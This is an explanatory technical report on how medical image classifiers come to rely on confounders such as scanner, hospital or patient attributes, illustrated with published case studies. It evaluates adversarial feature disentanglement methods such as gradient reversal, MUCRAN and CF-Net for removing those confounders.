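# Feature disentanglement and data augmentation against confounded features in medical image classifiers

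## How a medical image classifier comes to rely on a confounder

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray, and returns the probability that the patient has a given disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and developers fit their diagnostic rules to thousands of labelled images instead of writing them by hand. Ordinary training sometimes produces rules that use signs of the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex instead of signs of the disease. These factors are confounders, which here means anything other than the disease that is visible in the image and correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. Shortcut reliance is the degree to which a model's predictions depend on a confounder. Researchers have proposed two families of training methods to reduce it, feature disentanglement and data augmentation.

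### How training works

Developers usually split their images into three groups, as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes. The network learns its parameters from the training images, the developers choose settings with the validation images, and they hold back the test images to estimate how well the finished model will do on new patients.

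The network's encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a small final layer turns that list into a probability. The list can be very short, with only four numbers per image in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026). The final layer can use only the information in the representation, so many methods against confounders act on the representation.

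Training compares the network's output with the correct label and computes a penalty, the loss. The common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\right]$$

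Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Training this way is called empirical risk minimisation, or "ordinary training" in this report. The formula does not refer to disease. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that if the image contains an irrelevant feature $z$ that predicts $y$ well on the training data, the network can reach a low loss by computing a function of $z$ alone.

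Most studies score classifiers by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing yields 50%, and perfect ranking yields 100%. A value below 50% means that the model usually scores the healthy case higher.

### The causal graph

The disease and the confounder both affect the image, and they tend to occur together in the training data. A classifier can therefore infer the diagnosis either from the disease's effects on the image or from the confounder's. Inferring it from the confounder's effects works only where the two remain correlated.

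The correlation can have a biological origin or come from the way someone selected the patients, as *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) notes for patient sex. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, make the condition precise. They divide the image into disease features $X_Z$ and features $X_A$ that reveal a patient attribute, such as sex or race. The confounder's features are useless for diagnosis when

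$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z),$$

that is, when knowing them adds nothing to what the disease features already tell about the label $Y$. If the equation fails, a model that exploits $X_A$ does better on the training data, and ordinary training will push it that way.

A classifier is sometimes right to rely on a feature that is correlated with a disease. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and that link will persist in the clinic, so Jones and colleagues want a model that classifies brain scans to use it. Their rule of thumb is to imagine using the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the link would persist there. Researchers cannot tell from the images and labels alone, because a legitimate link and a spurious one can produce identical data.

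### Where confounders come from

Many confounders arise when the image is made. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their settings and the text markers that technologists place in the picture, and also in how many sick patients they receive. In the 2018 study, Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images carried a pneumonia label, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUROC of 86.1%. A network could also identify the hospital from the X-ray alone in more than 99.9% of cases. To test the effect, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training, as on those from the training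 hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

Patient characteristics can also be confounders. Age, sex and racial identity can all correlate with a diagnosis, and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reviews work reporting that networks can recognise all three from chest X-rays.

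Traces of treatment can also be confounders. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is often treated with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. A model that detects drains will therefore find many collapsed lungs, but mostly those that a doctor has already found. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses this pair as a test case, with training data in which 75% of the collapsed-lung images contain a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines drains, scanner make and sex together for the same disease. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that general-purpose models are also affected. When one was prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the top concepts it used corresponded to pacemaker wires and EKG leads.

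### A worked example

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 images, half come from diseased patients, and the confounder is the scanner type. The confounding strength, which is the percentage of images in which scanner type and diagnosis match, is 95%.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 475 | 25 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

A model that detects only the scanner, and labels every image from scanner A "diseased", is right on 950 of the 1,000 images. If the developers split off their test images at random, those images have the same 95% agreement between scanner and diagnosis, so the model scores about 95% again and the test doesn't reveal the problem.

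Other test sets can reveal that a model relies on the scanner. In a balanced test set, half of the diseased and half of the healthy patients come from each scanner, so the correlation is absent and the scanner model is right on 50% of the images. In an inverted test set, the correlation is reversed. 95% of the images show the combinations that were rare in training, and the scanner model is right on 5%. A model that uses only features of the disease should score about the same on all of these test sets. Müller and Berens train on data with this 95/5 split and build both kinds of test set by subsampling. An external test set, with images from a hospital or dataset not used in training, is closer to practice but harder to interpret, since many things change at once.

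A model that recognised the disease perfectly would be right on all 1,000 training images, but training does not find that model because disease signs are often subtle. Suppose the signs that the network can pick up give the right answer 80% of the time, and that they err independently of the scanner. The best way to combine the two cues is to add their log-odds. The scanner contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ and the disease signs $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$, so the combined model follows the scanner whenever the two disagree. Its yes-or-no answers are therefore the same as the scanner model's, even though it has also learned real signs of the disease. Its AUROC is about 98% on data like the training set, 65% on the balanced set and 8% on the inverted one, whereas the disease signs alone would have given 80% on all three.

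The classifier's reliance on the scanner depends heavily on confounding strength. If scanner and diagnosis had agreed in only 75% of the training images, the same arithmetic would have reduced the scanner's weight to 1.1, and the classifier would have followed the disease signs when the two conflicted.

### Documented cases

The best-known case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers rushed to build chest X-ray classifiers, often training them on COVID-19 images from one source and healthy images from another. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington rebuilt such models and tested them on images from elsewhere. The university's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), reported that performance stayed high on held-out images from the original dataset but accuracy fell by half on the external ones. To find the cause, the team swapped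 the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray. The models' performance depended on this text, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Changing the network architecture made little difference.

Janizek called the underlying condition "worst-case confounding". Source and diagnosis agreed in every training image, so there were no counterexamples like the 50 in the table above. He said the techniques researchers use against milder associations do not work when the association is perfect.

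Deleting the text markers would not have been enough, because the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, also differed in contrast and sharpness. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) altered the contrast or the sharpness of half of a set of normal chest X-rays and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Although their training images included no cases of COVID-19, these networks separated the positive from the negative images in COVIDx with an AUROC of 81% for contrast and 84% for sharpness. A diagnostic model that the team trained on COVIDx scored 100% internally but 57–61% on three external datasets. Another, which they trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals over the same months, scored lower internally, at 78%, but higher externally, at 75–79%.

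A classifier needs little to get a respectable score. In a deliberately absurd experiment, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a small standard network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. It reached AUROCs of 73% and 63%, respectively. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, so chance is a poor explanation for the results. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the models relied on things like differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site, and that attempts to remove these were only marginally successful because the network learned another cue when the researchers blocked one. This is a problem for any method that needs to know the confounder in advance.

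The same networks could also learn to tell the year of an X-ray. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the team's caution that a model able to learn a variable does not necessarily use it when trained for another task. A confounder is encoded if it can be read from the model's representation, but the model relies on it as a shortcut only if it changes the prediction. Studies often show that a confounder is encoded and suggest that the model uses it.

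*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates how a classifier can rely on a scanner's magnetic field strength, using breast MRI scans of over 900 patients from one institution. It trained networks to distinguish slices with a tumour from slices without. In the training and validation data, every tumour slice came from a 1.5 tesla scanner and every tumour-free slice from a 3 tesla scanner, while the test set consisted of 150 randomly chosen patients. Validation accuracy was 99%, but test accuracy was only 52% for one network type and 55% for another. The same networks reached 77% and 81% on the test set after a random split with the same number of training patients. The models trained on the confounded data had sorted the images by field strength, although the paper reports that people cannot distinguish the two kinds by eye. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar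 results.

Won and colleagues also correlated other factors perfectly with the label, but these had much weaker effects. Test accuracy was 71–72% with ethnicity as the confounder, 69–71% with menopausal status and 74–77% with type of planned surgery. Even when a confounder correlates perfectly with the label, it therefore also has to be easier to extract from the image than the disease to have a strong effect. Evidently, this is true of magnet strength but not of planned surgery.

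Evidence from *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, July 2026) is harder to interpret. The team started from a Canadian breast screening programme in which only 149 of 5,997 exams were suspicious. They trained a final layer on top of a fixed, mammography-trained encoder and obtained an AUROC of 73.7%. They then added abnormal cases from two outside datasets, one Chinese and one of digitised film. AUROC on the same Canadian test images fell, even though more positives ought to help. It was 64.4% with the Chinese cases, 64.0% with the film cases and 62.0% with both.

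Every outside image in training was positive, so outside origin predicted a positive label. The team had cropped away labels and markers and normalised all images identically, but a final layer trained to identify the source dataset still reached an AUROC of 99.98%. They concluded that the added cases had shifted the classifier towards detecting image source. However, this AUROC shows only that the model encoded the source, and another of their results suggests that it did not rely heavily on that information. When they tested the models on sets that included outside cancers but only Canadian healthy cases, AUROC was only about 65%, although a model that relied mainly on origin should have detected the outside cancers easily. Perhaps the outside cases, which are mostly obvious lesions, taught the model little about the subtle findings of a screening programme.

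Developers can remove the correlation between confounder and diagnosis by resampling the training images, which is called rebalancing. Disentanglement instead trains the encoder to keep confounder information separate from disease information in its representation, or to discard the confounder information. Augmentation alters image features such as contrast, colour and texture during training so that visible traces of the confounder no longer predict the diagnosis.

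## Adversarial training that removes the confounder from the features

Adversarial training adds a small second classifier that learns to predict the confounder from the encoder's representation, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. If this works, the final layer has no confounder information left to use. Developers must know the confounder in advance and have a label for it, such as the name of the hospital, for most of their training images. Many medical versions derive from a method that Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*.

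### One training step

The network has an encoder and two heads. From the encoder's representation of an image, the disease head predicts the probability of disease, and the confounder head predicts the confounder, such as the scanner used. In each training step, a batch of images passes through the encoder and into both heads, and the training algorithm computes one loss for the diagnosis and another for the scanner. It then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise with each parameter, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

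Training the encoder to lower the confounder loss would make its representation more informative about the scanner. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the confounder head. The layer leaves values unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the developers choose. The confounder head comes after the layer, so it receives the normal gradient and gets better at recognising the scanner. The encoder receives the reversed gradient, which pushes it towards a representation that hides the scanner.

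With $\theta_e$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_c$ for the parameters of the encoder, the disease head and the confounder head, the total loss is the disease loss minus $\lambda$ times the confounder loss:

$$E(\theta_e,\theta_y,\theta_c)=\sum_i \mathcal{L}_y^i(\theta_e,\theta_y)-\lambda\sum_i \mathcal{L}_c^i(\theta_e,\theta_c)$$

The encoder and the disease head minimise $E$. The confounder head maximises it, since its own loss enters with a minus sign. With learning rate $\mu$, the encoder's update is

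$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e-\mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial\theta_e}-\lambda\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial\theta_e}\right),$$

while each head simply descends its own loss.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows what $\lambda$ does. Suppose the representation is a single number $h$, and $h=1$ for a diseased patient from scanner A. The disease head gives this patient a 73% probability of disease, and the confounder head gives an 88% probability of scanner A. A higher $h$ would make both heads more confident. If the confounder head weights $h$ twice as heavily as the disease head does, the slope with respect to $h$ is −0.27 for the disease loss and −0.24 for the confounder loss. After the reversal, the slope for the encoder is $-0.27+0.24\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ the slope is slightly negative, so training still raises $h$. With $\lambda=2$ it is positive, so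 training lowers $h$, which removes information about the scanner but also some about the disease.

This problem is a minimax game, and its solution is a saddle point, where neither side can improve by changing only its own parameters. The stable outcome is a representation with the same distribution for both scanners, so the confounder head can base its predictions only on how common each scanner is. A representation that makes the head confidently wrong is not stable, because the head could correct itself by swapping its answers. The developers discard the confounder head after training, so the finished model needs only the image.

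Ganin and Lempitsky intended the method for labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another, and their second classifier learned to tell the sources apart. With labels only for plain handwritten digits, accuracy on digits blended into colour photographs rose from 57% to 81%. The method failed to adapt a classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, which look very different. In medical studies, the second classifier instead predicts the hospital, the scanner or a patient characteristic, and researchers usually have diagnoses for all their images. Müller and Berens include this version in their benchmark.

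### A test on COVID-19 X-rays

Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, tried the method on a very hard case. They trained on COVIDx to distinguish normal X-rays, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. COVIDx combines five sources, and an image's source almost entirely determines whether it shows COVID-19. Four small sources supplied all 421 COVID-19 images and 28 of the 6,040 images of other pneumonia. The fifth, a collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), supplied the other 6,012 pneumonia images and all 8,851 normal images. This is very close to what Janizek called worst-case confounding. The team used CC-CCII, a collection of more than 31,000 X-rays from Chinese hospitals, as an external test set.

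The team took fixed features from three existing networks and trained only a small network on top, which compressed the features to 64 numbers before passing them to the two heads. The first existing network, from the torchxrayvision package, was trained on chest X-rays that predate the pandemic. The second was trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The third was COVID-Net, which its developers had trained on COVIDx itself.

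They also changed the training procedure. After each pass through the data, they trained the confounder head to convergence while holding the small encoder fixed, so that the next updates worked against a head that was as good as it could get. This reduced the variation between training runs. It was also cheap, because the image features never changed and the team could store them. Their $\lambda$ started at 10 and fell towards 1 over at most 200 passes:

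$$\lambda_t=\frac{10}{1+9\,(t/200)^3}$$

Halfway through, $\lambda$ is still 4.7. The team wanted the confounder loss to dominate early and the disease loss to settle later, but did not test this schedule thoroughly against others.

They compared the method with two preprocessing steps that Tartaglione and colleagues proposed in 2020. In lung masking, a separate model finds the lungs and blanks out the rest of the picture, including any text markers. Histogram equalisation spreads each image's grey levels over the available range, so images no longer differ much in contrast. The table gives the AUROC on CC-CCII, averaged over the three diagnoses.

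| Fixed features | Ordinary training | Masking and equalisation | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchxrayvision | 55% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 64% | 67% | 73% | 73% |
| COVID-Net | 59% | 63% | 67% | 62% |

With torchxrayvision features, adversarial training raised external AUROC from 55% to 68%, the largest gain in the study. Internal AUROC fell from 97% to 90%. The team trained a probe, a small classifier on the frozen representation, to measure how much information about the source remained. Its AUROC for the source dropped from 94% to 56%, close to guessing. These changes would be expected if the ordinary model had been relying on the source.

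The preprocessing steps also helped, but they left much more information about the source. With the same features, the probe still reached 85% after masking and equalisation. Differences between hospitals therefore appear inside the lungs as well as around them, and are not limited to overall contrast.

Trivedi and colleagues write that adversarial training improved generalisation "in all cases", with or without preprocessing. The one exception in their results is COVID-Net features on masked and equalised images, where external AUROC went from 63% to 62%, a tie given the spread between runs. The claim does hold for accuracy, which rose from 44% to 45% in that comparison. More importantly, adversarial training improved weak models but brought none of them close to clinical use. No model exceeded an external AUROC of 73%, and the best external accuracy, averaged over the three diagnoses, was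 49%, where guessing gives 33%.

### Later tests across hospitals

Results were less encouraging in a more recent chest X-ray study, *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026). Bouaziz and Chebouba first trained an encoder on X-rays from two American hospitals without diagnoses, and in one version they added a confounder head for the hospital. They then froze the encoder, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on images from one hospital, and tested it on the RSNA collection. The adversarial step lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital from 98.9% to 85.0% (chance is 50%). Mean AUROC on the RSNA images fell from 78% to 72%, and its standard deviation over three runs rose from 2 points to almost 10. On a second test set AUROC rose from 73% to 80%, but that set contained only eight pneumonia cases.

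Differences in the training data may explain much of the gap between the two experiments. In Trivedi and colleagues' training set, source predicted diagnosis, so there was a shortcut to remove. Bouaziz and Chebouba's pneumonia classifier learned from only one hospital's images, so it could not have used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Hiding the hospital's identity could still have made the features more portable.

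Other studies report that removing the confounder barely reduces diagnostic performance. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, attached an adversarial layer to eleven frozen encoders, most of them large models pretrained on microscope images of tissue. The layer was trained to separate two types of breast cancer while hiding which of four hospitals had supplied the slide. For one encoder, Virchow, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 91% to 49%. The AUROC for classifying the cancer type fell by at most two points across all eleven encoders. However, the study balanced the cancer types and hospitals, so the hospital was already of little use for the diagnosis. All test patches also came from the same four hospitals as the training patches.

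In September 2026, Qasrawi, AbuGhoush and colleagues applied gradient reversal to lung CT scans from three Palestinian hospitals in *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification*. They trained 0.8 million added parameters, compared with 21.9 million in the whole network, and matched the AUROC of full retraining, at 97–99%. The method is therefore more efficient, but the results don't show whether it works at new hospitals, because the study had 264 patients and no external test set, as they acknowledge in their discussion.

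### Several confounders at once, or one at a time

Hospital images usually have more than one confounder. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (Leming, Das and Im, 2023) presents MUCRAN, a network trained on 17,076 routine brain MRIs from Massachusetts General Hospital to detect Alzheimer's disease while removing eleven confounders. These included age, sex, marital status and religion, as well as scanner settings such as pixel bandwidth.

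MUCRAN alternates between two training steps instead of reversing a gradient. In one, it freezes the heads and trains the encoder so that they output the correct diagnosis but the same fixed value of each of the eleven confounders for every image, as if all patients belonged to one age group and all scans came from one type of machine. In the other, it trains the heads on the true values. The effect is similar to that of gradient reversal, because the encoder learns to make all images look alike with respect to the confounders. After training, the AUROC of the network's own predictions for each confounder was within ten points of chance.

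In the main result, MUCRAN was 84.6% accurate on newer scans from the same hospital, against 72.5% for a network without the adversarial step. Leming and colleagues trained ten copies of each network and counted only the scans on which the average prediction was at least 90% confident, which left out many scans. Over all test sets, after they matched patients with and without Alzheimer's by age, MUCRAN scored 79.2% on the 706 scans that passed this filter, and the ordinary network scored 68.4% on 1,238. Without the filter, both scored 57.9% on the same 3,948 scans, where guessing gives 50%. The adversarial step may have made the network's confidence more reliable, but a stricter filter would probably have raised the ordinary network's score too. A fair comparison would keep the same number of scans for both networks.

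Two of the researchers, Leming and Im, have since built a larger successor, described in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (2025). They trained it on 183,018 images, and it reached AUROCs between 82% and 94% for several kinds of dementia on images from other hospitals. The model also used age matching, further loss terms and a filter for unusual images, so one cannot tell from the scores how much the adversarial part contributed. It did poorly when given only CT or PET scans. Leming and Im attribute this partly to the adversarial training, which pushed the encoder to make PET scans look like MRI scans, and partly to having few CT and PET scans.

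Removing one factor at a time can help show which ones matter. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading*, trained a model to recognise higher-grade prostate cancer on MRI, then trained twelve more versions, each with gradient reversal against a different variable. Removing age raised AUROC from 67.6% to 68.9%, removing alcohol use raised it to 69.0%, and removing prostate volume lowered it to 60.0%. On 576 external patients, removing volume lowered AUROC less, by 3.2 points, and removing age or alcohol use raised it by under one point.

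Wang and colleagues interpret a gain from removing a variable as a sign that the variable was a shortcut, and a loss as a sign that it carried useful information. The losses are fairly convincing, because removing volume also caused the largest loss with another type of network. The small gains are less convincing.

Ten of the twelve removals raised AUROC on the hospital's own patients, including the removal of the radiologist's suspicion score, which is not really a shortcut. Some of the gain may therefore come from adversarial training itself, regardless of which variable it removes.

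### Information that the confounder head misses

Features can still encode the confounder when the confounder head performs at chance level, because the head may be too simple or may lag behind the encoder. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports an example from text classification. During training, the adversarial head predicted a demographic attribute with 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. A new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the finished representation, reached 56.0%.

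There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Write $I(h;c)$ for the information that the representation $h$ contains about the confounder $c$, and $I_{\text{head}}(h;c)$ for the part that the head detects. *PASS* (2025), a paper on protecting private attributes, derives the difference:

$$I(h;c)-I_{\text{head}}(h;c)=\mathbb{E}_h\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(c\mid h)\,\|\,P_{\text{head}}(c\mid h)\big)\right]\ge 0$$

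The right-hand side measures how far the head's probabilities are from the best possible ones. It is never negative, so the head's estimate is only a lower bound on the information the features contain about the confounder. Training can push the estimate to zero and still leave any amount of that information in the features.

For example, suppose the representation consists of two numbers, each 1 or −1, which are equal for scanner A and opposite for scanner B. Neither number alone indicates the scanner. Under the usual loss, the best a linear head can do is predict 50% for every image, but a network with one hidden layer could identify the scanner every time.

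This limits what we can conclude from the probe results above, because both Trivedi and colleagues and Bouaziz and Chebouba used linear probes, which would miss such a pattern. The limitation is less serious for Trivedi and colleagues because their disease head was also linear. If no linear classifier can beat chance at predicting the source, then the average of any linear disease score, before conversion to a probability, is the same for every source. With a nonlinear disease head, the average score could still differ between sources.

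MUCRAN takes its confounder scores from the network's own heads and does not check them with a newly trained classifier. The same appears to be true of Zhang's hospital scores. For one of the encoders, hospital AUROC after training was 50% with no visible variation between test folds, as would happen if the head gave every image the same answer.

Freezing the encoder can also lead training to keep the unwanted features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a trainable linear layer on top of frozen features. Under its assumptions, a layer that mixes in the unwanted features can achieve a lower combined loss than one that uses only the wanted features, in which case training favours it. The confounder head is equally accurate on both layers, so its accuracy does not reveal the problem.

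### Unstable training and the choice of λ

Ordinary training goes downhill on one loss. Adversarial training has no single loss that everything descends, and it can go round in circles. Suppose the encoder represents scanner A as $h$ and scanner B as $-h$, and the confounder head multiplies this number by a weight $w$. Near the solution, where both are zero, the updates with $\lambda=1$ are approximately

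$$w\leftarrow w+\tfrac{\mu}{2}h,\qquad h\leftarrow h-\tfrac{\mu}{2}w.$$

While $h$ is positive, the head's weight $w$ grows. The growing weight pushes $h$ below zero, which swaps the codes of the two scanners, and the weight then falls until it also changes sign. Each step multiplies $w^2+h^2$ by $1+\mu^2/4$, so in this approximation $(w, h)$ spirals slowly away from the solution.

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) proved in *Domain Adversarial Training* that even near a well-behaved solution, gradient descent with a reversal layer is guaranteed to converge only if the learning rate stays below a limit. They replaced gradient descent with more accurate numerical solvers, which improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the training steps.

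Medical studies have run into the same difficulty. Bouaziz and Chebouba's results varied widely between runs. Leming and colleagues found that larger standard networks either failed to converge under MUCRAN's training or did worse than a plain network with four convolutional layers. When they tried an earlier adversarial method on several confounders, it often ended in mode collapse, in which the encoder gives very different images nearly the same representation.

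Developers also have to choose $\lambda$, and published values vary widely. *ClinRAG-GRAPH* (2026), which predicts the response of breast tumours to treatment, uses 0.05. Bouaziz and Chebouba use 0.2, Zhang 0.5, and Wang and colleagues 1.0. Ganin and Lempitsky raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training to keep the confounder head from disturbing the encoder while the head was still untrained. Trivedi and colleagues instead lowered it from 10.

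These numbers are on different scales. Ganin and Lempitsky's layer multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, while the later *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) multiplies the gradient by −1 and the confounder loss by $\lambda$. Zhang's equations apply $\lambda$ in both places, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives the confounder an effective weight of 0.25 in the encoder's update.

Tuning $\lambda$ on validation images is risky because the shortcut usually works on them too, so choosing the value with the best AUROC favours a $\lambda$ near zero. Ganin and Lempitsky suggested also checking that the confounder head's error is high, but a weak head has a high error too. Bouaziz and Chebouba chose their value partly by its AUROC on validation images from the target side. That avoids the problem, but it requires labelled images from the new hospital, and the result is no longer a clean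 test of performance at an unseen hospital.

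## Removing a confounder that is linked to the diagnosis

Gradient reversal pushes the encoder towards features that have the same distribution for every value of the confounder. When the disease is more common at one value than at another, a classifier cannot diagnose accurately from such features. An alternative is to make the features independent of the confounder only among patients with the same diagnosis.

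### Two kinds of independence

Let $h$ be the representation, $c$ the confounder and $y$ the diagnosis. Marginal independence, $h \perp c$, means that the representation carries no information about the confounder. Conditional independence, $h \perp c \mid y$, means that it carries no further information about the confounder once the diagnosis is known. If the final layer takes only the representation as input, its predictions have the same independence. Fairness researchers call these two properties of the predictions demographic parity and equalised odds (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023, *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*).

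Suppose a dataset has two equally large age groups, and 80% of the older patients but only 20% of the younger ones have the disease. If a model's yes-or-no predictions are independent of age, it labels the same fraction $p$ of each group as diseased. In the older group, the number of predicted cases can differ from the number of real cases only through errors, so the error rate there is at least $|0.8-p|$. In the younger group it is at least $|0.2-p|$. The average error is therefore at least

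$$\frac{|0.8-p|+|0.2-p|}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{0.8-0.2}{2}=30\%.$$

This holds for every $p$, even if the disease is obvious in every image. A perfect classifier would label 80% of one group and 20% of the other as diseased, which violates marginal independence. It does satisfy conditional independence, because every diseased patient gets a positive prediction and every healthy patient a negative one, whatever their age.

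Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result that under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their disease rates. In the scanner example with 95% confounding strength, 95% of scanner A's patients and 5% of scanner B's are diseased, so the average error is at least 45%. Labeling every patient as diseased would give an error of 50%. If the confounder is only partly removed and the model's positive rates for the two scanners still differ by 40 percentage points, the same argument gives a lower minimum average error of 25%.

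The damage also extends to test sets without the correlation. Suppose a model ignores the scanner, detects a fraction $t$ of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for a fraction $f$ of healthy ones. Its positive rate in the training data is $0.95t+0.05f$ for scanner A and $0.05t+0.95f$ for scanner B. Marginal independence requires these rates to be equal, which happens only if $t=f$ and the model is useless. To do better, the model has to use the scanner to offset the correlation, for example by missing most of the diseased patients from scanner A. Even with perfect disease signs, no classifier that satisfies marginal independence in training can exceed about 76% accuracy on the balanced test set. Petersen and colleagues warn that marginal independence may also require unequal treatment of similar patients.

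### CF-Net

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, aimed for conditional independence with CF-Net, which has an adversarial head for the confounder like the networks in the previous section. The diagnosis head learns from all patients, but the confounder head learns only from patients with one diagnosis, such as the healthy controls. Because these patients all have the same diagnosis, if a confounder such as age can be predicted from their features, the link between age and disease cannot be the reason.

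CF-Net can handle continuous confounders such as age. The confounder head outputs an estimate $\hat c$, and its score is the squared correlation between $\hat c$ and the true value within the chosen group $\rho$:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_c}\;\; \mathcal{L}_y(\theta_e,\theta_y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{corr}^2_{\rho}(c,\hat c)$$

Each iteration has three updates. The first trains the encoder and the diagnosis head on a batch from the whole training set. The second trains the confounder head on a batch from group $\rho$ while the encoder stays fixed. The third changes the encoder to lower the correlation while the confounder head stays fixed. This enforces independence in only one diagnostic group, so the features could still reveal age among patients with the disease.

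Zhao and colleagues first tested CF-Net on recognising HIV infection from brain MRI. The 122 patients had a mean age of 51 and the 223 controls a mean age of 45, so age was a confounder. HIV accelerates brain ageing, so they trained the confounder head only on controls, who show normal ageing. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients and on controls. On all subjects, CF-Net scored 74.1% and an ordinary network 71.6%. On a subset with matched ages, CF-Net scored 74.2% and the ordinary network 68.4%. CF-Net found 63% of the younger HIV patients in this subset, and the ordinary network found 36%.

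The team also trained a new confounder head to predict age from the finished features of the controls. For held-out controls, the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.95 with the ordinary features and 0.12 with CF-Net's.

In the second experiment, the networks predicted sex from the brain MRIs of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The girls were further into puberty on average, which made pubertal stage a confounder. The team tried training the confounder head on three different groups of subjects. The table gives balanced accuracy.

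| Training | All subjects | Matched for puberty | Early puberty | Late puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| CF-Net, both sexes | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| CF-Net, girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| CF-Net, boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

When CF-Net's confounder head was trained on both sexes, which made marginal independence the goal, the network did worse than ordinary training in every column of the results table. Training the head only on boys gave a score 1.5 points lower than ordinary training overall but 8.3 points higher for subjects in early puberty, where the ordinary network tended to mistake girls for boys.

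In theory, conditioning on girls should have worked equally well. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of the confounder. The boys covered all pubertal stages, but few of the girls were at an early stage, so a head trained on girls could learn little about how early puberty looks on a scan. This explanation is plausible and suggests choosing the group with the widest spread of the confounder. However, the three variants were compared on the same subjects used for the final scores, so the best variant's advantage may be partly luck.

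*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* returned to this task in 2025.

In that paper, BR-Net, an earlier adversarial method from the same group, reached 82% accuracy without conditioning on sex. The paper cautions that a higher score on this task may come from "cheating" by using the confounder.

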